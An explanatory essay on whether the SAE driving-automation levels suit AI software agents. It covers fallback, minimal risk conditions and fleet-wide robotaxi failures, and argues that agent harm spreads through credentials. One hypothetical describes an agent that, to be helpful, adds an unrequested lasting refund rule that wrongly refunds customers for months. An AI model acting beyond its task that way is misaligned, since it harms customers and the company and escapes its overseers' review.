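# Bounded vehicle harm and spreading agent harm: what driving automation levels assume about severity

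## What are driving automation levels, and what is a software agent?

The driving automation levels are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, that describe how a human and a machine divide the work of driving a road vehicle. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes them as J3016. A software agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through other software, such as an email account or a company database, with some independence from the person who set the task. Software agents have little in common with vehicles, but researchers who want to grade agents' independence have repeatedly used the driving levels as a model.

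### The six levels

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. It adopted most of an earlier scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level, full driving automation. An SAE committee wrote the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

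SAE defines driving as the moment-to-moment operation of a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, but not choosing a destination or deciding when to set off. SAE sorts driving features by which parts of driving they do, who steps in when they can no longer do them, and whether they work only under certain conditions.

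| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Human and system, one job each | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human, who must stay ready | Limited |
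| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a Level 1 feature. A feature that also keeps the car in its lane is Level 2, and the driver must still watch the road the whole time. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes Levels 0 to 2 as "you drive, you monitor". A typical Level 3 feature drives the car by itself in a freeway traffic jam. The person behind the wheel may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals them to.

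At Level 4, nobody in the car has to do anything. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, classifies Waymo's driverless taxis as Level 4. A Level 5 system could drive wherever a typically skilled human can. Passengers can ride in a Level 4 taxi, but consumers cannot buy a Level 4 or Level 5 car, according to NHTSA. Few cars on sale offer Level 3.

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 1 on the highway and at Level 4 while it parks itself. Automatic emergency braking does not count toward any level because it acts only briefly and does not change who or what is driving.

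### Fallback, minimal risk condition and operational design domain

Three terms from J3016 matter for everything that follows.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road type, weather, time of day, speed and geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

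The *fallback* is the response when the system can no longer drive normally, because something has broken or the vehicle is leaving its operational design domain. If a human performs the fallback, they may continue driving manually, whereas a system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

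Suppose a car's radar sensor fails and the system can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. A Level 3 system prompts the human to take over, then slows down and keeps driving for several seconds to allow an orderly handover. After that, the human has to deal with the failure. A Level 4 taxi with an empty driver's seat can't hand over to a human. If the same sensor fails in a city center, the system uses the equipment that still works to turn on the hazard flashers, steer to the shoulder, park and summon help. SAE gives this sequence as its example of a Level 4 fallback after a system failure. Once the car has parked, it is in a minimal risk condition and the fallback is over.

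Depending on the failure and the traffic, a Level 4 system may pull over, stop in its own lane, or drive the vehicle back to its depot. Level 5 systems need a fallback too, because a snowstorm that no human could drive through would also stop them. The car would then pull over and wait. In rare cases a failure disables the driving system altogether, for instance when the main power and then the backup power fail. The vehicle may have a separate function that stops it wherever it is when this happens, but SAE doesn't count that emergency stop as a fallback and leaves it outside the levels.

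The fallback also separates Level 3 from Level 4. Makers and regulators had evidently found that boundary hard to draw, since the main change in the 2021 revision was a clearer account of it, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A Level 3 system may be able to park itself on a clear shoulder, but it remains Level 3 as long as it needs a human when there is no clear shoulder.

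### What a level number means

People often read the levels as a safety rating or a ladder of progress. SAE International disclaims both readings.

J3016 defines a vocabulary for describing driving automation and imposes no requirements. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote human for the fallback, an engineer can correctly object that it does not meet the definition of Level 4, but cannot conclude from J3016 that the feature is unsafe or that its maker has broken a rule. Lawmakers or standards bodies who want rules have to write them separately.

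SAE holds that no practical set of tests could establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. The level describes who is supposed to do what, so it does not change when the person or the feature performs poorly. If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car falls asleep, that person is still supposed to be ready to take over, and the feature is still Level 3. A Level 4 prototype also stays Level 4 when the company puts a test driver in it to supervise.

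The numbers are also nominal rather than ordinal, meaning they name the levels without ranking them. SAE explicitly denies that Level 4 is "better" or more sophisticated than Level 3. For example, some airport shuttles have run without drivers on enclosed tracks for decades, which makes them Level 4, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer. For the same reason, SAE rejects fractional levels such as 2.5.

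Much of this may not reach the people who use the levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. Car buyers consider the levels when choosing a vehicle, and manufacturers and policymakers rely on them to communicate. But the study found a mismatch between the taxonomy's terms and what its audience understands by them. It also found that a clearly better scheme would be hard to devise. J3016 remains the most widely used taxonomy, and its success is a large part of why it appeals to people in other fields. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI agents by risk, cites the driving levels as evidence that a graded scale can serve as a basis for both regulation and industry practice.

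### How a software agent acts

Agents have no standard definition comparable to J3016, and even the leading AI companies emphasize different things, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. In the broadest sense, a driverless taxi is also an agent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile a Waymo car alongside a language model with tools. The problem of spreading harm arises with agents that act through software.

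Such an agent is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model can only produce text by itself, so developers enable it to act by giving it *tools*, which are functions the agent can call to fetch information from an outside source or send information there. The model runs a tool by outputting a *tool call*, which contains the tool's name and the details the tool needs. To send an email, for example, the model outputs the name of the email tool, an address, a subject line and a message.

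A software agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and a description of the available tools, then writes a tool call. An ordinary program around the model carries out the call and returns the result as text, such as the contents of a file, an error message or a list of customers. The model uses that result to write the next call. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. Many agents also store notes that they can consult later in the same task or in a different one. Some create sub-agents, which each handle part of the task, as the trade publication TechInformed noted in its report on guidance issued jointly in 2026 by cybersecurity agencies in five countries, including the United States and Britain.

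An agent needs *credentials* to use most business software. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system. For each request, the system checks whether the credential is valid and what it permits, but normally not what the request is for. A token that lets an agent change one file in a collection will therefore often let it change the others too.

An *integration* is a lasting connection between the agent and another product. It combines the tools for that product with a credential that gives access to it, so an employee has to connect the agent to the company's email only once. Common integrations link agents to email, databases, payment systems and code repositories, where programmers store and share source code.

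### One ordinary task

Imagine a company that sells subscriptions online. Its checkout page has a bug that charges some customers twice. An employee asks an agent to fix the bug, refund the people it affected and tell them what happened. A competent agent might work through these systems:

1. **The issue tracker**, where staff log faults. The agent reads the complaints and the engineers' notes on them.
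2. **The code repository.** The agent searches the checkout code and finds that a slow response from the bank causes the page to send the charge again. It writes a correction and saves it to the repository.
3. **The testing and deployment service.** The agent starts the company's automatic tests. When the corrected code passes, the service installs it on the live servers that customers use.
4. **The customer database.** The agent looks up which accounts paid twice, and retrieves their names and email addresses.
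5. **The payment system.** The agent orders a refund for each duplicate charge.
6. **The email service.** The agent writes an apology and sends it to every customer on the list.
7. **The staff chat.** The agent posts a summary for the employee who asked, then goes back to the issue tracker and closes the complaint.

This is ordinary work that a junior programmer and a customer support worker could do in an afternoon, using the same seven systems and much the same permissions. At first, the agent only reads from the issue tracker and the database. In the other systems, it makes changes in the company's name. Two of the seven systems also extend its actions outside the company, because refunds pass through banks and apologies go to other people's mailboxes.

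Several authors have adapted the driving levels to software agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turned them into six grades of autonomy for AI agents in general, and *Data Agents* (2026) cites them as the inspiration for its six-level scale of agents that work with data. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also adapts the fallback, replacing the minimal risk condition with a rollback of the software to a stable state.

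When a Level 4 taxi performs its fallback, one vehicle stops at one spot on a road. The agent in the example changes live servers, starts money transfers between banks and writes to a list of strangers, and a mistake in any of those steps would have affected everything the step reached. The question is whether the template still works when harm is not confined to one place.

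## What limits the harm that one vehicle can do?

A road vehicle does most of its harm by hitting things. It can deliver only the energy it carries, only to what is in or near its path, and only until it stops. These limits follow from the laws of motion, so they hold whether a human or a machine is driving.

### Energy, place and time

The energy of a moving vehicle is half its mass times the square of its speed:

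*E* = ½*mv*²

A 2,000 kg car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) has ½ × 2,000 × 30² = 900,000 joules (900 kJ) of kinetic energy. At 15 m/s it has 225 kJ. Halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. In a crash, this energy bends metal, breaks bones and pushes other objects aside. The only other sources of energy in a collision are fuel, cargo and the motion of whatever the car hits.

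Braking limits how far the harm can reach. A vehicle that slows from speed *v* at a steady rate *a* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 m/s every second, so it needs 900/14, or about 64 m, to stop from 30 m/s and 16 m to stop from 15 m/s. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at the higher speed covers another 45 m before braking, for a total of about 109 m. Anyone farther along the road than that, or well to the side of it, is safe from this car. If the brakes fail, the car may roll for more than a kilometer on level ground, but it still threatens only the people along its path.

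A car takes a little over four seconds to brake to a stop from 30 m/s, but a collision is much quicker. If the car hits a concrete wall at that speed and slows evenly as its front end crumples by 0.6 m, its average speed during the impact is 15 m/s, so the impact lasts 0.04 seconds. The people inside slow down at more than 75 times the acceleration of gravity. A crash with a rollover or several impacts may last a few seconds. After that, the wreck injures nobody else unless it catches fire or another vehicle runs into it.

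These limits are higher for a loaded truck. The table assumes a 36,000 kg truck, close to the usual legal maximum on US interstate highways, and gentler braking of 5 m/s².

| Vehicle | Speed | Energy | Braking distance | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2,000 kg | 15 m/s | 225 kJ | 16 m | 2.1 s |
| Car, 2,000 kg | 30 m/s | 900 kJ | 64 m | 4.3 s |
| Truck, 36,000 kg | 15 m/s | 4,050 kJ | 23 m | 3.0 s |
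| Truck, 36,000 kg | 30 m/s | 16,200 kJ | 90 m | 6.0 s |

At the same speed, the truck has 18 times the car's energy but needs only about 40% more road to stop. Most of the extra danger is to other people. If the truck hits the back of a stationary car at 30 m/s and the two move on together, their shared speed is about 28.4 m/s, by conservation of momentum. The truck's driver may well survive the 1.6 m/s loss of speed unhurt, but the car gains 28.4 m/s almost instantly. According to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, 5,340 people died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2024; 70% were in other vehicles and 17% were in the truck.

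### How many people a crash kills

US police reported about 6.2 million crashes in 2024, and roughly one in 170 was fatal. NHTSA counted 36,297 fatal crashes and 39,254 deaths, an average of 1.08 deaths per fatal crash.

Few fatal crashes kill far more people than the average. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, sorted the fatal crashes of 2022 by number of deaths in *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025).

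| Deaths in the crash | All fatal crashes | Share | Fatal crashes with a large truck | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,541 | 93.2% | 4,761 | 90.2% |
| 2 | 2,238 | 5.7% | 413 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 319 | 0.8% | 78 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 91 | 0.2% | 22 | 0.4% |
| 5 or more | 32 | 0.1% | 5 | 0.1% |

About 7% of fatal crashes killed more than one person, and about 1% killed three or more. Three crashes nationwide killed eight or more.

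Fatal crashes involving a large truck killed an average of 1.12 people, compared with 1.08 for all fatal crashes. Neither average can fall below one because only crashes with a death are counted, so deaths beyond the first make a fairer comparison. There were about 12 of these per 100 fatal truck crashes and 8 per 100 fatal crashes of all kinds. The truck figure is 50% higher, though a truck may carry 18 times the energy. Once a truck has enough energy to kill everyone in the car it hits, extra energy adds little to the death toll, and the number of people nearby matters more.

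A road crash in the United States therefore usually kills no more than one or two people, though it can kill more. Chinese authorities investigate every crash that kills at least three people and publish the results. *Multivariate analysis of roadway multi-fatality crashes using association rules mining* drew on 1,068 of these investigations from 2015 to 2020, and more than five people died in 35% of the crashes. These cases show that a road crash can kill more people than the American averages suggest, as could easily happen if a full bus crashed. The sample excludes all smaller crashes, so it can't show how common such disasters are.

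The ceiling applies to the number of victims in one crash. It does not limit the harm to each victim, who may be killed, and it does not keep the total number of deaths low. Road crashes killed about 107 people a day in the United States in 2024, nearly all of them in crashes with one or two deaths. The total fell to an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026).

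### Tankers, pile-ups and blocked roads

Kinetic energy does not include the energy released when fuel or cargo burns. Burning a liter of gasoline releases about 32 million joules, so two tablespoons hold as much energy as the 2,000 kg car has from moving at 30 m/s. The cargo of a tanker truck carrying 30,000 liters of gasoline holds about 60,000 times the truck's kinetic energy at highway speed. A fire can burn for hours and injure people who were never in the truck's path. Some chemical cargoes are worse in this respect because toxic gas drifts with the wind.

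Releases of hazardous cargo are a small part of the road toll. Of the 5,837 large trucks in fatal US crashes in 2022, FMCSA found that 156 carried hazardous cargo, and the cargo escaped from 47. The escaped cargo was a flammable liquid in 30 of those cases and a gas in five. No truck crash that year, with or without hazardous cargo, killed more than six people. Three truck crashes killed eight or more in 2021, but FMCSA's count doesn't show what those trucks were carrying. Death counts also leave out evacuations and polluted ground. A tanker can do harm over a wider area and for longer than a car can, but its cargo is finite, so the danger passes when the fuel has burned or the gas has thinned out, although cleanup may take much longer.

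A pile-up can do more harm than the first vehicle's energy alone would allow, because the first crash blocks the road and every vehicle that arrives too fast to stop adds its own energy to the wreck. In fog, a driver who can see 50 m ahead cannot stop in time at 30 m/s, because reacting and braking take about 109 m. At 15 m/s, the same driver can stop in less than 40 m. The pile-up grows until there is a gap in the traffic or drivers can see the wreck early enough to stop.

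Pile-ups are the closest thing on the road to harm that spreads from one system to another, but a pile-up in one city can't cause a crash in another because it spreads only between vehicles that are near each other. Large pile-ups are also rare among fatal crashes. Only 11 of the 39,221 fatal crashes in 2022 involved ten or more vehicles, and the average fatal crash involved 1.54 vehicles. From 2020 to 2022, FMCSA counted 31 fatal crashes with ten or more vehicles, and 26 of them involved a large truck.

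A stationary vehicle has no kinetic energy, but it can still do harm by being in the way, for example by delaying an ambulance on its way to a patient across town. In the months before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco officials recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Emergency crews warned at the time that stalled cars could delay them.

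When a stopped car blocks a road, the limits on place and time both weaken. The harm begins after the car has stopped, gets worse the longer it stays there, and can affect someone the car was never near. The harm is still fairly contained, because one car blocks one stretch of road, and only until somebody moves it. It is much greater when hundreds of cars stop at the same time.

### One fault in many vehicles

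Tanker accidents and pile-ups begin with the failure of one vehicle. Cars that share software or a network can also fail together from one cause, even when they are miles apart.

The best-known warning came in 2015, when security researchers used the internet to shut off a Jeep's engine while someone was driving it. The weakness was in the entertainment system, which connected to the Sprint mobile network. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, found that some of these systems accepted connections over that network, so an attacker with access to it could try to reach them remotely. Pickup trucks, sedans and sports cars had the same equipment. Fortune (2015) reported that Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, and then another 7,810. The company knew of no injuries from the flaw.

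The researchers took over one car, and nobody showed that an attacker could take over thousands at the same moment. But if an attacker had switched off the engines of one percent of the recalled vehicles at once, about 14,000 drivers would have lost power.

The shared network also made part of the repair very quick. Fiat Chrysler announced that it had closed the route through the network by July 23, 2015, according to *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Over Hacking*, a Cars.com report. The vehicles themselves took far longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 38% of them as dealt with in the first return, from October 2015, and nearly 99% in July 2017.

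Robotaxi fleets have made shared faults more visible, because every car in a fleet runs much the same driving software. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026 after several cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites. The fault was present across the fleet, but it did damage one car at a time, when a car came upon a type of closure it handled wrongly. Each incident was ordinary and local, and Waymo could respond before most of its cars had met the same situation.

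A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, came with no such warning. A fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of the city, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. By Waymo's count, its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). An occasional request would do little harm on a normal day, but that evening requests surged, replies were slow, and cars stood waiting in traffic lanes and intersections. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

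The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. That figure is uncertain, since Fortune (2025) reported at the time that Waymo operated "hundreds" in the city. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized but declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car.

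Stopping and requesting help is sensible when one car can't handle a situation. When a whole fleet does it, all the cars need help from the same few people. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Mexico Business News.

Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, but without a power cut. Shortly before 9 p.m., more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries. Caixin Global (2026) did report minor collisions, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. It was at least partly luck that nobody was hurt on the elevated roads.

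The Chinese government responded as if the problem extended beyond Baidu. It stopped issuing new licenses for Level 4 vehicles, which also held back Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

Cars can also fail together without sharing a fault, because they are in the same traffic. After the July 4 fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, dozens of Waymo cars sat in heavy traffic, and some ran out of charge and blocked the road. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also reports that one car drove over a lit firework and burned. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* lists no injuries. The fire destroyed one car, while the flat batteries added to a traffic jam across a whole district.

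A shared cause can make many cars fail at once without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis has a one in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls per day, and the chance that even a hundred stall on the same day is practically zero. If the cars instead stall only when a central server fails, which happens on one day in 1,000, the average is still one stalled car per day, but all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. Insurers call this kind of exposure accumulation risk. The harm can also grow faster than the number of stalled cars, because a city has a limited number of tow trucks and alternative routes.

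Each car in Wuhan could still do only as much physical harm as its mass, speed and stopping distance allowed, and none could hit anything on the far side of the city. But those limits don't restrict how many vehicles fail at once. That depends on how many run the same software or rely on the same network, and that number is rising. By August 2026 Waymo had driverless cars on the streets of 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they had no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

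## Where do the driving levels take bounded harm for granted?

SAE International's J3016 sorts driving features by who does which part of the driving and under what conditions. It has no rating for how severe a crash could be, and a car can kill at any level. Its references do not include ISO 26262, the standard carmakers use to rate vehicle hazards. They do include a US manual for classifying traffic accidents, but none of the level definitions uses it.

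Neither "risk" in J3016's term *minimal risk condition* nor "catastrophic" refers to the severity of harm. "Risk" here means the likelihood of a crash, and SAE uses "catastrophic" for an event that disables the driving system. Such an event may hurt nobody if the car rolls to a halt on an empty road, while a fully working system can kill someone by making a misjudgment at a crosswalk.

Any assumptions about severity are therefore implicit, and readers have to infer them from what SAE could safely leave out because it was writing about road vehicles.

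### The fallback ends when the vehicle stops

In section 8.5 of J3016, SAE International states that reaching the minimal risk condition "concludes the fallback response". The driving system may then disengage, and someone else handles anything that happens later. In one of SAE's examples, a delivery vehicle on a campus parks at the roadside after a failure, and a remote driver takes it back to its yard.

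Ending the fallback with a stopped car is reasonable, because the car can no longer run into anyone. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) write in *When Stopping Fails* that this assumes less motion means less risk, and that the assumption holds only if everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

Now suppose the agent from the subscription company orders 4,000 refunds, each for ten times the right amount. An employee notices and shuts the agent off. The agent has stopped, like a parked car, but the bank already has the orders and pays them out overnight. The AAM/5C model, which replaces the minimal risk condition with a rollback to a stable state, would not solve this by itself, because a rollback can restore the company's own software but not the bank's records.

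### A stopped car can still be in danger

Even on a road, "stopped" and "safe" are different things. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith examined the problem in a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, which asks whether a car that has stopped in an active traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition. Smith gives three examples, all with a Level 4 feature:

- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car cannot reach the shoulder.
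- A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle, whoever is driving.
- The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can still move, but the system cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear.

With the broken driveshaft or the blizzard, no driving system could do better than stop in the lane. After the deer strike, a system with enough working sensors would have reached the shoulder. Under J3016, all three stops still qualify as minimal risk conditions, because what counts as one depends on the type and extent of the failure.

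Smith proposes splitting "minimal risk condition" into two terms. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the system can reach with whatever still works. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state a driving system should reach, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. After the deer strike, the car stops in the lane when it should have stopped on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed, even if the failure is forgivable.

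Without this distinction, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, every system that reliably stops the car reaches it, so every such feature would be Level 4 and Level 3 would disappear. Yet the standard example of Level 3 has long been a feature that stops the car, often in its lane, when the human fails to take over. Smith admits that the proposal has a drawback, since engineers would have to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either. ISO and SAE International have been preparing a revision since 2023, but the 2021 definition is still current.

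Later work supports Smith's doubts. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, argue that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adopts an earlier distinction between this condition and a safe state, because the condition may still carry more risk than people accept. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop itself and traced what might follow from five of them, so their results are informed judgment rather than measurement. They point out that a stop on the shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes, and that a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. They found no detailed rules for getting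 a car out of its minimal risk condition in EU, German, Swiss or US requirements.

Sometimes the fallback does harm even when it works as intended. Tandon and colleagues report that during severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

Smith's repair works for cars because people can broadly rank the places where a car might stop. A wide shoulder is better than a narrow one, and either is usually better than a traffic lane. There is no such general ranking of stopping points for agents. The subscription company's agent could halt between sending the refunds and sending the apologies with little harm, but if it halted between removing the old checkout code and installing the new code, nobody could buy anything. The right place to stop depends on the task, and an agent that has just failed may struggle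 to work it out.

### One feature on one vehicle

A level applies to the feature in use on a particular vehicle. SAE International includes this in its basic definitions. A driver is someone who drives "a particular vehicle", and operation is the whole task of driving "a given vehicle".

SAE has terms for the people and companies that dispatch fleets of driverless vehicles, authorize their trips and manage emergencies. But in SAE's example, the dispatching company checks each vehicle and switches on its driving system separately. The fleet has no level of its own, and a Level 4 taxi keeps that level whether its operator runs one car or 4,000.

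Counting harm one car at a time already works less well for the robotaxi stalls in San Francisco and Wuhan. Kröger and Brettin restrict their analysis to private cars and note that the shoulder may not have room for several cars from a fleet. But each car still has its own mass and speed, so an engineer can at least estimate collision damage for each one separately.

An agent has no physical boundary like a vehicle's, and it can split its work among many copies. If the subscription company's agent divides the customer list among 50 sub-agents and gives them all the same faulty rule for recognizing a duplicate charge, all 50 will start issuing wrong refunds. A car cannot copy itself during a trip, so SAE never had to decide what level the copies would have. A label that describes how closely a human supervises an agent's work does not show how many copies are doing it.

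### Driving comes in trips

SAE International defines a trip as a vehicle's entire journey from its starting point to its destination. SAE also uses trips to define the minimal risk condition, which a car enters when its trip "cannot or should not be continued", and to classify features. A traffic jam feature is a *sub-trip* feature because a human has to drive for at least part of every trip, while a driverless taxi has a *full-trip* feature. A taxi may work all day, but it makes separate trips within a period of service set in advance.

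The danger from driving ends when the trip ends. Once the passengers have left and the car has parked, no steering or acceleration from the trip continues.

An agent's task also starts with a request and finishes with an answer, but its effects can continue after the task ends. Suppose the subscription company's agent finishes its refunds and then, to be helpful, adds a rule to the payment system that refunds the second payment whenever a card pays the same amount twice within an hour. The employee is pleased and closes the task. For months, the rule refunds customers who deliberately bought two subscriptions, one for themselves and one as a gift. The agent never broke down, so nothing triggered a fallback, and the task ended long before anyone noticed the missing money.

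### The operational design domain also limits harm

One of SAE's examples of an operational design domain restricts a vehicle to a military base and a top speed of 25 miles per hour, which in effect limits the severity of the harm it can cause. At that speed, a 2,000 kg car has about 125 kJ of kinetic energy, roughly a seventh of what it has at 30 m/s. As long as it stays on the base, it also cannot hit anyone outside.

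SAE International explains that these restrictions generally reflect what the technology can handle, and may also reflect business considerations such as revenue and risk management. Limiting harm is not their stated purpose, but they do limit it, because a vehicle can hit people only where it drives. Makers design Level 3 and Level 4 features to enforce these restrictions, so a feature will not switch on outside its domain. Level 5 features have no such domain, but the laws of motion still limit each car.

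An employer could give an agent a similar domain by restricting it to the email system, office hours and 100 messages an hour. These limits on place, time and speed are much like the ones on the military base. If the agent then emails the full customer list to the wrong person, it has stayed within all three limits, but the recipient can forward the list to anyone, so the effects can spread outside the domain.

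Anyone who borrows only the level numbers loses even this partial protection. SAE treats the division of roles and the operating conditions as separate dimensions, and says that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both. A description of a Level 4 feature, for example, must also include the roads, speeds and weather it is designed for.

### The worst case is much the same at every level

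SAE International applies its levels to vehicles ranging from slow shuttles to commercial trucks, so the severity of the worst possible crash varies enormously. It depends on the vehicle's mass, speed and surroundings, and hardly at all on its automation level.

When a car's highest-level feature is Level 4 automated parking, that feature is probably also its least dangerous, because it works at walking pace in a car park. A change of level may make a crash more or less likely, but it does not give the car more energy. The levels can therefore describe the roles of driver and system and leave out severity without misleading an engineer, who knows how much harm a car can do.

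Agents with the same grade can differ widely in the worst harm they could do. One agent might sort a person's holiday photographs, while another rewrites a company's checkout code and installs it on the live servers, both without supervision. Both do the whole job and handle their own failures, so they would get the same high grade on a scale modeled on J3016. Yet the first might lose some photographs, while the second could overcharge every customer. A third agent might draft payments from the company's account and ask an employee to approve each one. It would get a lower grade than the photo sorter, although a single mistaken approval could cost far more than the photographs are worth.

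### Can other standards supply the missing severity rating?

SAE could fairly reply that a taxonomy of roles has no reason to mention severity, because other standards deal with it. In a 2021 SAE International interview, the chair of the committee behind J3016 described a plan to keep the document at a high "Constitution" level while other task forces work out the details in specific areas. Safety specialists read J3016 the same way. Philip Koopman's *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) warns that a car that meets only the minimum requirements for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe.

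The reply is sound for cars. Kröger and Brettin describe two standards as mandatory for showing that an automated vehicle meets the current state of technology. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A maker that labels a feature Level 4 still has to work out how badly a failure could injure someone. Adding severity to the levels would duplicate that work and complicate a scale that people already misread. Kim and colleagues instead recommend that a future taxonomy describe the system's capabilities and operating domain separately from the human's responsibilities.

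The supporting rules have gaps. According to Kröger and Brettin, both ISO standards cover the vehicle only until it stops, so like J3016, they assume the problem ends there. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that German legislation on Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles does not clearly define "safety" or "risk". But a hazard that these rules miss still involves a vehicle of known mass and limited speed.

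The reply fails when someone applies the driving levels to agents without the other standards. The agent scale then has the division of roles, but not the hazard ratings or the physical limits that made it safe to leave severity out of the driving scale. This omission matters most if people then treat an agent's level as a measure of risk.

There are signs that people might equate a system's independence with the severity of the harm it can cause. Kim and colleagues found that people use SAE's levels as a ranking, with higher levels seen as more advanced or more desirable, despite SAE's disclaimer. Their main evidence is a workshop with seven experts in Europe, so it cannot show how common this is, and ranking levels by sophistication is different from ranking them by danger. The TrustX framework comes closer because it cites the driving levels as a precedent for grading agents by risk. The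 citation does not commit TrustX to equating independence with severity, but a regulator in a hurry could easily do so.

If a regulator required an outside audit for every agent at Level 4 or above, the photo sorter would need one, but the agent that drafts payments would not, because an employee approves each payment. The amount of money in the account would not affect whether an audit was required.

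## By what routes do the effects of an agent's actions spread?

How far the effects of an agent's mistake could spread depends on which systems and people the agent is connected to, and on how readily each of them passes the effects on. A regulator cannot tell this from the agent's autonomy level.

### Reach as a graph

The *reach* of an action is everything it can affect, directly or through others. Many engineers call this the "blast radius", although the effects of a wrong refund rule, unlike those of a blast, do not weaken as they spread. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, includes in it everything one mistake can affect before a system requires new authorization.

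A diagram can show an agent's reach. Each dot is a system, record or person, and an arrow points from one dot to another wherever control of the first gives some influence over the second. The agent's reach is every dot you can get to from the agent by following the arrows.

Suppose the subscription company also runs a smaller agent that sorts bug reports. It can use the issue tracker, the staff chat and the code repository. Years ago, an engineer saved a key to the payment system in one of the repository's files:

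```
agent ──> issue tracker
agent ──> staff chat
agent ──> code repository ──(saved key)──> payment system
```

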